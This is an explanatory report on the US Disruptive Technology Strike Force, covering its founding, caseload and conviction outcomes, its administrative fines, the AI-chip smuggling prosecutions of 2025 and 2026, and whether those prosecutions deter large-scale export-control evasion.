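# The US Disruptive Technology Strike Force: its cases, results and critics

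## What is the Strike Force, and which cases count as its own?

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force is a joint unit of the US Justice and Commerce Departments. It coordinates criminal cases against people who illegally buy, ship or steal sensitive American technology for China, Russia or Iran. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, announced it in London on 16 February 2023, as Lopez-Casero and Crosby reported in *DOJ creates Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023).

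Two agencies lead the Strike Force: the National Security Division at Justice and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at Commerce. The division handles espionage, terrorism and export crimes, while BIS writes and enforces US export controls on goods with civilian and military uses. At the launch, the co-leaders were Matthew Olsen from the division and Matthew Axelrod from BIS. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, joined as partners. The prosecutors came from 14 US Attorneys' Offices, the regional offices that bring most federal criminal cases. The Commerce Department's launch announcement grouped these offices into 12 metropolitan regions, with two offices each in the New York and Washington regions.

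At a summit in Phoenix in February 2024, marking the unit's first anniversary, Olsen and Axelrod added three metropolitan areas and a fifth agency, the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, whose agents work for the Pentagon's inspector general. All 15 "local cells" gave reports there, according to the Justice Department's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit*. *In the ‘Strike Zone’*, a review of the unit's record by three Pryor Cashman lawyers in the New York Law Journal in September 2025, lists the new prosecutors' offices as being in North Carolina, Texas and Georgia. If each of those states has one new office, the unit covers 15 regions and 17 US Attorneys' Offices.

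The Strike Force's founders had advanced technologies in mind. The Commerce Department listed supercomputing, artificial intelligence, quantum computing, advanced manufacturing and the biosciences, and warned that adversaries could use them to design weapons, speed up military decisions or break encryption. The actual cases cover a wider range of goods. Some involve quantum cryptography or source code, but lawyers at Pryor Cashman also found cases involving fire-suppression equipment, laser welding tools, and parts for aircraft, missiles and drones.

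Besides prosecuting cases, the two departments promised to train field offices, build closer ties with the intelligence agencies, and analyze data to find suspicious trade. Ukrainian officials explained at the Phoenix summit how Russia uses advanced technology in the war, and company and university staff attended the summit's second day. The Justice Department separately hosted South Korean and Japanese officials to compare methods.

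### Export controls and the penalties for breaking them

Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Many controlled items have ordinary uses. Isostatic graphite, one of the materials in the Strike Force's cases, goes into brakes and gaskets, but it can also help to produce nuclear fuel. Sanctions, which the Treasury Department runs, bar Americans from any dealings with a listed country, company or person.

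For decades, US export controls rested on statutes that Congress let lapse and on the president's emergency powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave them a permanent basis. They also apply abroad. According to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026), a company that makes goods overseas with American technology can face US criminal charges if it sells them to a restricted buyer.

A single scheme usually breaks several laws, so prosecutors combine charges. In the 2024 case against Denis Postovoy, a Russian citizen living in the United States, prosecutors alleged that he violated export law by buying microelectronics for drones from unsuspecting American firms and sending them to Russia with false licence applications or no licence. He allegedly moved the goods through Hong Kong and Europe, a practice called transshipment, which can hide the real destination, and prosecutors added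 a smuggling charge. They also charged a money-laundering conspiracy because the payments allegedly ran through intermediate bank accounts that hid their Russian source.

Each charge has its own ceiling:

| Charge | Maximum prison term per count |
| --- | --- |
| Wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act | 20 years |
| Smuggling goods out of the United States (title 18, section 554) | 10 years |
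| Money laundering (title 18, section 1956) | 20 years |
| Theft of trade secrets (title 18, section 1832) | 10 years |

An export violation can also bring a fine of up to $1 million. Trade-secret theft differs somewhat because the crime is taking the information, whether or not anything is exported. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft after copying his employers' files on infrared and image sensors.

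BIS can also act without a criminal conviction. It can issue a temporary denial order, which suspends a party's right to take part in US exports, or impose an administrative penalty, which is a civil fine. It can add foreign parties to the Entity List, and nobody may then send them controlled US goods without a licence. These may be the only measures with any practical effect on a foreign distributor whom American police cannot arrest.

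A tally of prosecutions leaves out cases that companies settle before any charge. The German manufacturer Bosch agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over allegedly improper exports to the Chinese company Huawei, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute, Law360 reported in *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. The two departments gave the Strike Force the task of strengthening administrative enforcement, but BIS could already issue fines and denial orders before 2023, so a given fine or order is not necessarily the unit's work.

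### What makes a case a Strike Force case

The same problem affects prosecutions. The Strike Force coordinates agents and prosecutors who already worked on export crime and who still bring such cases without it. For example, a 2024 indictment charged Jeffrey Nader, a Californian, with trying to send nearly three dozen aircraft components to Iran, including some for the F-4 fighter jet. A Commerce Department agent stopped every piece before it left the country. The FBI's Washington field office and BIS investigated, and an assistant US attorney in Washington prosecuted the case with a lawyer from the National Security Division. All of these offices would exist without the Strike Force.

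One paragraph near the end of the Justice Department's *California Man Indicted for Unlawfully Exporting Aircraft Components to Iran* links the case to the Strike Force. In it, the department says the prosecution is being coordinated through the Strike Force, an interagency unit led jointly by Justice and Commerce. It describes the unit's purpose as pursuing illicit actors, protecting supply chains and keeping critical technology from authoritarian and hostile states, and says the unit draws on powers from across the government for criminal and administrative enforcement. The department uses much the same wording in other releases.

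That paragraph supplies a workable rule: a prosecution is a credited case only if an official document attributes it to the Strike Force by name. Without such a rule the unit's record could swell with other people's work. The Strike Force announced 14 cases in its first year. The National Security Division's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section charged 139 cases of all kinds in fiscal 2024 alone, according to the Justice Department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget*. Those include espionage and other matters outside export control. (The division gives 139 as the number of defendants too, so one of the two figures is probably a slip.)

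Cases involving AI chips, the high-end processors that companies use to train and run AI models, are the most likely to be wrongly counted as the Strike Force's. On 17 November 2026, the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) described an investigation by the Strike Force's two parent departments into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 and asked the chipmaker Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments had not announced charges against Megaspeed and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

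The departments created the Strike Force for this kind of joint work, but they did not name it in their statement. They also claimed 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and an eighteen-fold rise in export-control penalties compared with the Biden administration, for which they gave no dollar figures. The statement alone does not justify crediting the Strike Force with any of these results, though a separate release could still link it to one of the six investigations.

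The rule could understate or overstate the Strike Force's work. A press officer may leave the paragraph out of a press release about a case the unit did coordinate. "Coordinated" is also vague, since it could mean that the Strike Force found the crime, lent an analyst or only held a meeting. A count of credited cases therefore measures what officials have claimed for the unit, not what would have gone unpunished without it.

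### Its status since January 2025

The Strike Force dates from the Biden administration. On 5 February 2025, Pam Bondi's first day as attorney general, her office disbanded a closely related group, Task Force KleptoCapture, which had pursued the assets of Russian oligarchs. It also ended the Foreign Influence Task Force and ordered that the resources of such initiatives go to fighting drug cartels, as Hussein and Tucker reported in *Trump's DOJ dumps Biden-era task force* (2025). They did not list the Strike Force among the groups disbanded.

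Eight weeks later the Strike Force received credit for a new case. On 1 April 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a complaint against two Iranians, Hossein Akbari and Reza Amidi, and their company, Rah Roshd. The Justice Department's *Iranian Company and Two Iranian Nationals Charged* alleges that the men sought American parts for Iranian attack drones and paid suppliers through shell companies. They allegedly posed as representatives of firms in the United Arab Emirates and Belgium, in part by using an email address with a misspelt company name. Prosecutors also accused them of supporting the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military that the US government lists as a terrorist organisation. The Treasury Department sanctioned a related network the same day. Akbari and Amidi were still at large, and no court had tested the charges.

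The Strike Force can be credited in a case about a scheme that began before the unit existed. According to the complaint, the alleged scheme began in January 2020. In September 2022, five months before the Strike Force was created, Ukraine's air force shot down a drone containing American parts, at least one from a Brooklyn company. The department credited the unit with coordinating the actions of 1 April 2025, but did not claim that it had uncovered the scheme.

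In September 2025, the lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal described the Strike Force as still operating. Their evidence was the Rah Roshd case, so their article adds little to the April release. They expected the unit to last but thought it might shift its focus from Russia towards China.

No official document from 2026 is known to name the Strike Force. The name does not appear in the National Security Division's budget submission for fiscal 2027 or in the Justice Department's two-page summary, *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance*. The omission is slightly more significant because both documents list export-control enforcement among the division's priorities and mention a newer unit, Joint Task Force October 7, which investigates the Hamas attack of 2023. It is still weak evidence that the Strike Force has ended, since budget papers don't list every working arrangement and a local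 US Attorney's Office could easily have credited the Strike Force in a later press release. There is also no known order closing the Strike Force, whereas a memo ordered the closure of KleptoCapture.

The Strike Force also has no clear successor. In November 2026 the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). Its job is to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. It targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse the technology. The summary of the department's announcement in J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) mentions neither export controls nor the Strike Force.

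The decline in the workforce behind the unit is much better documented. The National Security Division fell from 434 positions in 2024 to 321 in 2026. Its Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, which supplies prosecutors for cases like Nader's, went from 45 criminal prosecutors in mid-2024 to 27 about a year and a half later. The section's workload stayed at roughly 1,500 matters, and the division told Congress it needed to rebuild the section's staff.

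## How many cases has it brought, and how did they end?

The latest known official total is 26 criminal cases, published on 2 January 2025 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review*. Prosecutors unsealed the Rah Roshd case three months later, which would bring the total to at least 27.

Officials have not always counted the same thing. A case is one court file, which can cover several people and dozens of charges, each a formal accusation of a specific crime. Prosecutors can charge people they have little hope of catching. An arrest puts someone in custody, sometimes in a foreign country that must then agree to hand the person over. Only a conviction, through a guilty plea or a verdict, establishes guilt.

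The Justice Department gave the first tally on 16 May 2023, when it announced the unit's first round of cases (KTAR, *2 Russian nationals arrested in Arizona as part of sensitive technology crackdown*, 2023). It gave the next in an anniversary fact sheet, *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024). In a later speech, *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks at the Disruptive Technology Protection*, Monaco gave figures for arrests and guilty pleas but not for cases. The transcript is undated, but she mentioned that the president had signed the law on TikTok that week, which points to late April 2024.

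The September 2024 total comes from a Justice Department release, which the local news site Texas Border Business reprinted as *Three Cases Tied to Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. Axelrod gave a total of 25 in a speech that December, according to WorldECR's *Export control enforcement ‘transformed’ since Ukraine invasion, BIS says* (2024). The breakdown by year comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement* review for 2024.

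| Date | Cases to date | Other figures given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 May 2023 | 5 | 4 arrests |
| 16 February 2024 | 14 | 1 guilty plea; denial orders against 29 entities |
| Late April 2024 | Not given | 16 arrests; 4 guilty pleas |
| 16 September 2024 | 24 | 34 defendants |
| 9 December 2024 | 25 | None |
| 2 January 2025 | 26 | 15 of the cases brought in 2024 |

The February 2024 fact sheet is the only announcement that gives the number of both cases and convictions. It lists 14 cases, all recently brought at the time, and one guilty plea. The official figures therefore can't be used to calculate an up-to-date success rate. In the December speech, Axelrod claimed record numbers of convictions and months of imprisonment, but for BIS as a whole.

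### Checking the totals

The first tally, of five cases and four arrests, matches the Justice Department's fact sheet, which dates five cases to May 2023. The fact sheet reports the arrests of Oleg Patsulya and Vasilii Besedin, who share a case, and of Nikolaos Bogonikolos and Liming Li. It reports only charges against Weibao Wang and Xiangjiang Qiao.

The split by year is less certain. If 15 of the 26 cases belong to 2024, then 11 belong to 2023, and the fact sheet dates 11 of its 14 cases to 2023. But the department dates one of those 11, the case against Baoxia Liu and three other Chinese nationals, to January 2023, a month before the Strike Force existed. BIS lists what appears to be the same case under 2024, with charges against four Chinese nationals over American parts for organisations tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and defence ministry, so the department probably meant January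 2024.

Correcting the date leaves ten cases in 2023 and 16 in 2024, one more than BIS claimed for 2024. BIS may have copied the wrong date, or one of the cases that officials later added to the total may have begun under seal in 2023. The discrepancy affects the split between the two years but not the total of 26.

Monaco's numbers are plausible too. The fact sheet reports 12 arrests and lists Maxim Marchenko only as charged, but he later went to prison, which makes 13. The other three arrests probably came in newer cases. Kristina Puzyreva pleaded guilty in February 2024. Patsulya and Besedin did so in April, as the Justice Department announced in *Russian Nationals Admit to Illegally Sending Controlled Aviation Technology to Russia*. The fourth plea could be Marchenko's or that of Nikolay Grigorev, another defendant in a Russia case.

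BIS gave a total of 26 cases but did not list them. The 14 first-year cases, three from September 2024 and the case against Jeffrey Nader come to 18. The names of the other eight could not be confirmed, so a conviction rate for the full caseload cannot be calculated. A September 2025 article in the New York Law Journal put the number of charged cases at "at least twenty", below the official total.

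### What became of the first 14 cases

The first-year cases have had the most time to reach an outcome. The department sorted them by destination, with seven for Russia, four for China and three for Iran. These categories are slightly imprecise. For example, the department lists the case against Hans De Geetere, a Belgian, under China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement* review for 2023 gives the alleged destinations as China and Russia.

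In the table, "unconfirmed" means that there may have been a later plea, trial, sentence or dismissal. The last confirmed status of seven cases (Bogonikolos, Li, Wang, De Geetere, the Bazzazis, Liu and Qiao) comes from the February 2024 fact sheet.

| Defendants | Destination | Last confirmed outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oleg Patsulya, Vasilii Besedin | Russia | Both pleaded guilty; 70 months and 24 months |
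| Nikolay Goltsev, Salimdzhon Nasriddinov, Kristina Puzyreva | Russia | All pleaded guilty; Goltsev 40 months, Puzyreva 24 months, Nasriddinov's sentence unconfirmed |
| Maxim Marchenko | Russia | Convicted; 36 months |
| Ilya Kahn | Russia | Pleaded guilty; sentence unconfirmed |
| Nikolay Grigorev, Nikita Arkhipov, Artem Oloviannikov | Russia | Grigorev pleaded guilty, sentence unconfirmed; the other two at large in May 2024 |
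| Arthur Petrov | Russia | Freed in a prisoner swap, April 2025 |
| Nikolaos Bogonikolos | Russia | Arrested May 2023; later outcome unconfirmed |
| Chenguang Gong | China | Pleaded guilty; 46 months |
| Liming Li | China | Arrested May 2023; later outcome unconfirmed |
| Weibao Wang | China | Left for China; later outcome unconfirmed |
| Hans De Geetere | China | Arrested in Belgium, December 2023; later outcome unconfirmed |
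| Abolfazi Bazzazi and his son Mohammad | Iran | Charged February 2024; later outcome unconfirmed |
| Baoxia Liu and three others | Iran | Charged, probably January 2024; later outcome unconfirmed |
| Xiangjiang Qiao | Iran | Charged May 2023; later outcome unconfirmed |

Courts have convicted at least nine of the 23 defendants (39%), in at least six of the 14 cases (43%). If they have since convicted Bogonikolos, Li and De Geetere, the totals rise to 12 defendants and nine cases. The totals could rise further if police have caught any of the defendants whom the fact sheet lists only as charged. None of the nine known convictions is known to have followed a trial.

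At last report, four of the 23 defendants (17%) were beyond the reach of American courts: Arkhipov, Oloviannikov, Wang and Petrov. The department reported charges but no arrest for seven more, all in the Iran cases. If those seven are still free abroad, the share rises to 11 of 23, or 48%.

Prosecutors have confirmed convictions in five of the seven Russia cases, one of the four China cases and none of the three Iran cases. The difference probably has more to do with where the defendants were than with how strong the evidence was. Kahn, Nasriddinov and Grigorev did business in Brooklyn, Patsulya and Besedin lived in Florida, and agents arrested Goltsev in a New York hotel room. But Liu and Qiao allegedly supplied Iran through Chinese companies, and Wang, a former Apple engineer accused of stealing source code for autonomous systems, left the country after agents searched his home.

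The Strike Force also shares credit for every confirmed conviction among its first 14 cases except Gong's. The others came from the seven Russia cases, which, according to the fact sheet, prosecutors brought in partnership with Task Force KleptoCapture. Bondi disbanded that task force in February 2025.

The United States released Petrov, a Russian-German citizen, in a prisoner exchange, and no conviction of him is known. Police in Cyprus arrested him in August 2023 on charges of buying American microelectronics for a supplier to Russian weapons makers, and Cyprus extradited him in 2024. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States exchanged him on 10 April 2025 for Ksenia Karelina, a Russian American whom Russia had convicted of treason for donating about $52 to a charity aiding Ukraine. The exchange took place in Abu Dhabi, according to Shelton (2025) in *Russia frees Ksenia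 Karelina in prisoner swap with US*.

### How long the sentences were

The six confirmed sentences range from 24 to 70 months and average 40. The longest is less than a third of the 20-year maximum for a single wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act.

That longest sentence went to Patsulya in April 2025. He and Besedin took orders for parts from Russian buyers, mostly commercial airlines, and bought the parts from American suppliers, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Export Control Evasion Scheme Sentenced to 70 Months in Prison*. In September 2022 they travelled to Arizona to buy brake assemblies for the Boeing 737 and told the seller the parts were going to Turkey. Russian airlines had sent at least $4.58 million through Turkish banks to accounts associated with Patsulya's company. He must forfeit that amount, including a luxury car and a boat. American authorities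 stopped several shipments of the brakes before they left the country.

Goltsev received a much shorter sentence, 40 months, for what looks like a more dangerous trade. He used two Brooklyn companies to buy electronics for Russian buyers, including military companies, and one made hundreds of shipments to Russia worth over $7 million. Some of the components later turned up in Russian weapons that Ukraine had seized. The goods travelled through front companies in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates. When a co-defendant suggested naming a Chinese end user to an American supplier, Goltsev replied, "yes should be ok." The government had seized about $1.68 million in connection with the scheme by January 2025.

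Sentence length is a poor guide to the military importance of the goods. Patsulya had also pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy, and the judge increased the sentence because he had led the scheme and laundered the money in a sophisticated way. Puzyreva, Goltsev's wife, handled the proceeds of the electronics scheme and received 24 months.

It is unclear whether their co-defendant, Nasriddinov, has been sentenced. He agreed to plead guilty to one export-control count in the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2024). The department's *Canadian National Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison* (January 2025) describes him as awaiting sentencing in its main text, but includes him in a list of "Defendants Previously Sentenced" at the bottom.

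Marchenko received a three-year prison term in July 2024 for supplying Russian buyers with military-grade micro-displays. Three years of supervised release follow the prison term, according to Legal Newsline's *Russian national sentenced for illicit procurement network involving US-made military-grade electronics* (2024).

Two more men have pleaded guilty, but no sentence is confirmed for either. Kahn pleaded guilty on 7 November 2024, according to the IRS's *Businessman pleads guilty to export, tax charges*. He owned two companies that claimed to develop security software and test silicon wafers, but the Justice Department described them as fronts for sending electronics to Elvees, a Russian firm. Grigorev admitted conspiring to defraud the United States and faced up to five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Brooklyn Resident Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Unlawfully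 Export Dual-Use Electronics*. The law firm Willkie (2024) noted that the court had set his sentencing for 14 August 2024.

Of the defendants in the strike force's first-year China cases, only Gong has a confirmed sentence. A judge in Los Angeles sentenced him to 46 months in prison on 17 November 2025, a date inferred from *California Man Headed to Prison for Stealing Missile Defense Secrets* (2025), and ordered him to pay a $100,000 fine and $77,408 in restitution. Gong copied more than 3,600 files from an employer during a few months in the job, including more than 1,800 after he accepted a post at a competitor. The files included blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches from space. The Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* puts the value of the company's most important secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars.

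That release does not mention the Strike Force. Gong's prosecution is still a credited case, because the department had attributed it to the unit in the 2024 fact sheet. But a count based only on sentencing releases would miss it.

### The cases of September 2024

The three cases that the department announced on 16 September 2024 are less advanced. Police had arrested two of the four defendants by that day.

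Agents arrested Denis Postovoy, the alleged supplier of drone electronics to Russia, in Sarasota, Florida, that morning. He was in detention awaiting trial a year later, the New York Law Journal reported. A week before the announcement, agents had arrested Samer Bhambhani, a Massachusetts resident, and a court then released him on conditions. Prosecutors allege that Bhambhani and a Russian, Maksim Teslenko, falsified export papers to send laser welding machines to a plant in Yekaterinburg. The plant belongs to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, and Teslenko allegedly knew the machines were for its nuclear weapons work. Teslenko was at large overseas. The alleged conspiracy ran from about 2015 to at least 2021, so it had apparently ended before the Strike Force began.

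The remaining case includes no export charge. Song Wu, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned aerospace and defence company, allegedly created email accounts in the names of American researchers and asked their colleagues for restricted software. The targets worked at NASA, in the armed forces, at universities and in private companies. Song faces 14 counts of wire fraud and 14 of aggravated identity theft, and has not been arrested. The FBI and NASA's inspector general investigated. BIS, which co-leads the Strike Force, does not appear among the investigators in either Song's case or Postovoy's.

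On the same day, the department announced hacking charges in Chicago against another Chinese national, Jia Wei. It listed them after the paragraph about the Strike Force and did not attribute them to the unit, so this count excludes them. The New York Law Journal counted five Strike Force prosecutions that month, presumably including two from separate announcements.

### Fines and denial orders

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits the Strike Force with one large fine. In 2024 the electronics maker TE Connectivity paid $5.8 million after telling BIS that it had exported items without authorisation to parties tied to Chinese military electronics programmes. BIS described the items as "low-level". In November 2024 BIS (2024) announced that its updated collection of enforcement examples included the first Strike Force case to end in a stand-alone administrative penalty. The announcement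 did not name the company, but it was almost certainly TE Connectivity, since the 2024 review lists no other fine under the Strike Force. The case was civil, so it is not one of the 26 criminal cases.

The $300 million penalty against the disk-drive maker Seagate is more than 50 times larger, but it does not appear to be a Strike Force case. BIS imposed it in April 2023, two months after the Strike Force's launch, because Seagate had kept shipping millions of drives to Huawei after its two main competitors stopped. BIS listed the penalty separately from the Strike Force in its 2023 review, but that alone proves little, since its 2024 review also listed Gong's arrest outside the Strike Force heading. The November 2024 announcement is better evidence, because it called a later fine the Strike Force's first stand-alone administrative penalty. Seagate's earlier penalty was also of that kind,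 so it would have been the first if it had been a Strike Force case.

In 2024 BIS also imposed fines of $3.3 million on a Californian company that had exported transistors to Russia and $500,000 on the chipmaker GlobalFoundries for shipments to a Chinese company on the Entity List. It did not attribute either of these smaller fines to the Strike Force.

BIS also issued a temporary denial order related to the first round of cases in May 2023. It cut off five entities and two of the defendants from US exports because, according to BIS, they had diverted civilian aircraft parts to Russia. One order can therefore cover several parties, and the fact sheet's figure of 29 is the number of entities, not orders. The department said the 29 included airlines, freight forwarders and defence companies but did not name them. BIS's 2024 review gave no newer figure for the Strike Force's denial orders, but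 reported that the unit had nominated 22 parties to the Entity List for trying to obtain American goods for China's quantum programmes. Nominations from BIS's entire enforcement arm added more than 340 parties to the list that year.

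## Do its prosecutions deter large-scale smuggling?

There is little sign that the prosecutions deter large-scale smuggling, although deterrence is hard to observe because people who decide against smuggling never appear in court. Officials had credited the Strike Force with 26 criminal cases by January 2025, and the known ones mostly involve individuals or small trading companies. In one of the larger cases, Nikolay Goltsev's group sent goods worth over $7 million to Russia. In a much larger New York case with no known link to the Strike Force, prosecutors allege that three men diverted about $510 million of AI servers to China within a few weeks of 2025.

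Dollar values exaggerate the difference. In another recent case, servers allegedly cost about $280,000 each, so an amount equal to Goltsev's entire trade would have bought about 25 of them. Some of the cheap components he traded turned up in Russian weapons. But if the aim is to keep AI computing power out of China, the amount of hardware smuggled matters, and the cases credited to the strike force look small by comparison.

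### The AI-chip prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Five prosecutions over such chips became public between November 2025 and October 2026. The middle column contains only allegations, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Alleged scale | Last confirmed status |
| --- | --- | --- |
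| Hon Ning Ho and three others (Florida, November 2025) | 400 chips exported; two further exports stopped | All four arrested; later outcome unconfirmed |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas, December 2025) | At least $160 million of chips exported or attempted | Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong pleaded not guilty |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others (New York, March 2026) | $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million diverted within weeks | Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Ruei-Tsang Chang at large |
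| Stanley Yi Zheng and two others (Georgia, March 2026) | $170 million order, never completed | All three in custody or surrendered; later outcome unconfirmed |
| Greg Lui (California, October 2026) | Over $300 million of servers smuggled | Arrested; later outcome unconfirmed |

The alleged methods were similar. Buyers named false customers, misdescribed the goods in shipping papers or sent them through third countries, usually in Southeast Asia.

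Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers for AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The department alleges that at least $510 million of those servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but does not give a total for all the servers sent there. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) gives $2.5 billion as the amount the men conspired to divert, while FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, puts the April and May shipments at only $150 million. The department's figures are the better guide because it brought the charges.

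Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. The plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Sentencing is due in September 2027, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has said that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

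Operation Gatekeeper produced the first guilty plea over smuggled AI chips, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Hsu, who pleaded guilty, and his Texas company received over $50 million from China to help fund the trade, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. His sentencing was set for 18 February 2026, but the outcome is unconfirmed.

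The Ho case is much smaller. Its four defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China and bought chips through a Florida company that called itself a realtor but never handled any property, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The 400 chips that left the US were Nvidia A100s, an older model.

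Lui, who owns a computer supplier near Los Angeles, is the most recent defendant. The Justice Department announced three charges against him in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that, according to the indictment, Lui's company took in over $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping firms between January and October 2024. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received them.

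The minimum figures for Gatekeeper, Liaw and Lui add up to about $970 million of alleged smuggling, including some attempts. If all the servers in the Liaw case went to China, the total would be nearly $3 billion. Either way, the total is only a minimum for the whole trade, since prosecutors can't charge anyone over undetected shipments. Estimating the share they catch would require a reliable independent measure of total smuggling, perhaps from Chinese data-centre inventories or resale markets.

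Prosecutors in Taiwan have also brought such cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reported.

### Whose cases are these?

The Justice Department's main announcements of the Ho, Gatekeeper, Liaw and Zheng cases do not name the Strike Force. Whether the department has credited the unit in the Lui case is unconfirmed. Officials used to mention the unit readily. In *Justice Department Announces Five Cases*, the 2023 announcement of the unit's first cases, Matthew Axelrod of BIS presented those cases as the reason for setting up the unit.

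The chip cases do involve the Strike Force's agencies. All four of its investigative agencies (BIS, the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service) worked on the Zheng investigation. A lawyer from the National Security Division is helping to prosecute the case in Georgia, where the Strike Force expanded in 2024. This doesn't show whether the Strike Force coordinated the work. The new administration may just have been less interested in using a Biden-era name.

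On the available evidence, the unit has no confirmed AI-chip prosecution. There is therefore no basis for crediting it with the $50 million seized in Gatekeeper, or for blaming it in particular for the $510 million that allegedly got through. The lack of such a case is still awkward for a unit whose founders listed AI among the technologies to protect.

The chip cases are more useful as evidence about whether prosecutions deter smuggling in general. If large, well-publicised prosecutions by the parent departments do not deter smugglers, the Strike Force's smaller ones are unlikely to.

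### Profit against risk

In the simplest model of deterrence, a crime is worth committing if the profit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

The figures in this example are invented. A smuggler buys servers for $45 million and sells them in China for $50 million, for a profit of $5 million. The chance of conviction is 5%, and the smuggler considers the likely prison term and fine as bad as losing $20 million. The expected penalty is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, so the deal looks attractive. The chance of conviction would have to reach 25% for the expected penalty to match the profit.

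Seizures reduce a smuggler's expected profit faster than prosecutions do. If the authorities seized one order in ten, the smuggler would make $5 million on each of the other nine and lose $45 million on the one seized, leaving no profit even if nobody went to prison.

The real profit margins are unknown, and the thinner they are, the more a seizure hurts. But messages in the Zheng case suggest how the alleged smugglers saw the trade. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, one defendant, Matthew Kelly, drafted a note to possible partners in March 2024 that promised "millions of dollars in profits per order". Zheng told him to remove the references to China because they would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly replied that he had already told other people much the same, Zheng said nobody could use mere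 talk as evidence against them.

If the allegations are true, Zheng knew about the law and worried about it a little, but he didn't strongly expect to get caught. The Strike Force had announced 14 cases by then, none of which is known to have concerned AI chips, and the first guilty plea for smuggling them came 19 months later.

The dates of the other cases support the same conclusion. The alleged schemes all began after the Strike Force's launch: Zheng's in May 2023, Ho's in September 2023, Liaw's in October 2023 and Hsu's in October 2024. Prosecutors say the Liaw scheme became more brazen over time, and the scheme's busiest known weeks came after officials had credited the Strike Force with 26 cases.

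Gatekeeper, announced in Texas on 8 December 2025, did not stop everyone either. Ten days later, a camera allegedly recorded Sun and others preparing fake servers for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China long before. Anyone who had already shipped them would have a strong reason to keep up the deception despite the Texas case, so the episode is better evidence of willingness to cover up an old crime than of willingness to start a new one.

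Court files cover the people whom the threat of prosecution failed to stop. They would not include a server salesman who read about Goltsev's arrest and turned down a suspicious order. The cases therefore show that prosecutions did not stop all large-scale smuggling, but there might have been more of it without the prosecutions.

### The case for the prosecutors

Investigations take years, so it may be too early to judge. The defendants in the Zheng case placed their main order in October 2023 and faced charges 29 months later. The payments cited in the Lui case ended in October 2024, almost two years before the arrest. The current cases concern decisions made between 2023 and 2025, when hardly anyone had gone to court over AI chips. If the arrests have discouraged new schemes in 2026, the court record may not show it until 2028.

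That reply also weakens the prosecutors' case, because punishment deters less when it is slow. A broker who can make several million dollars now may not care much about an arrest that could come in two or three years.

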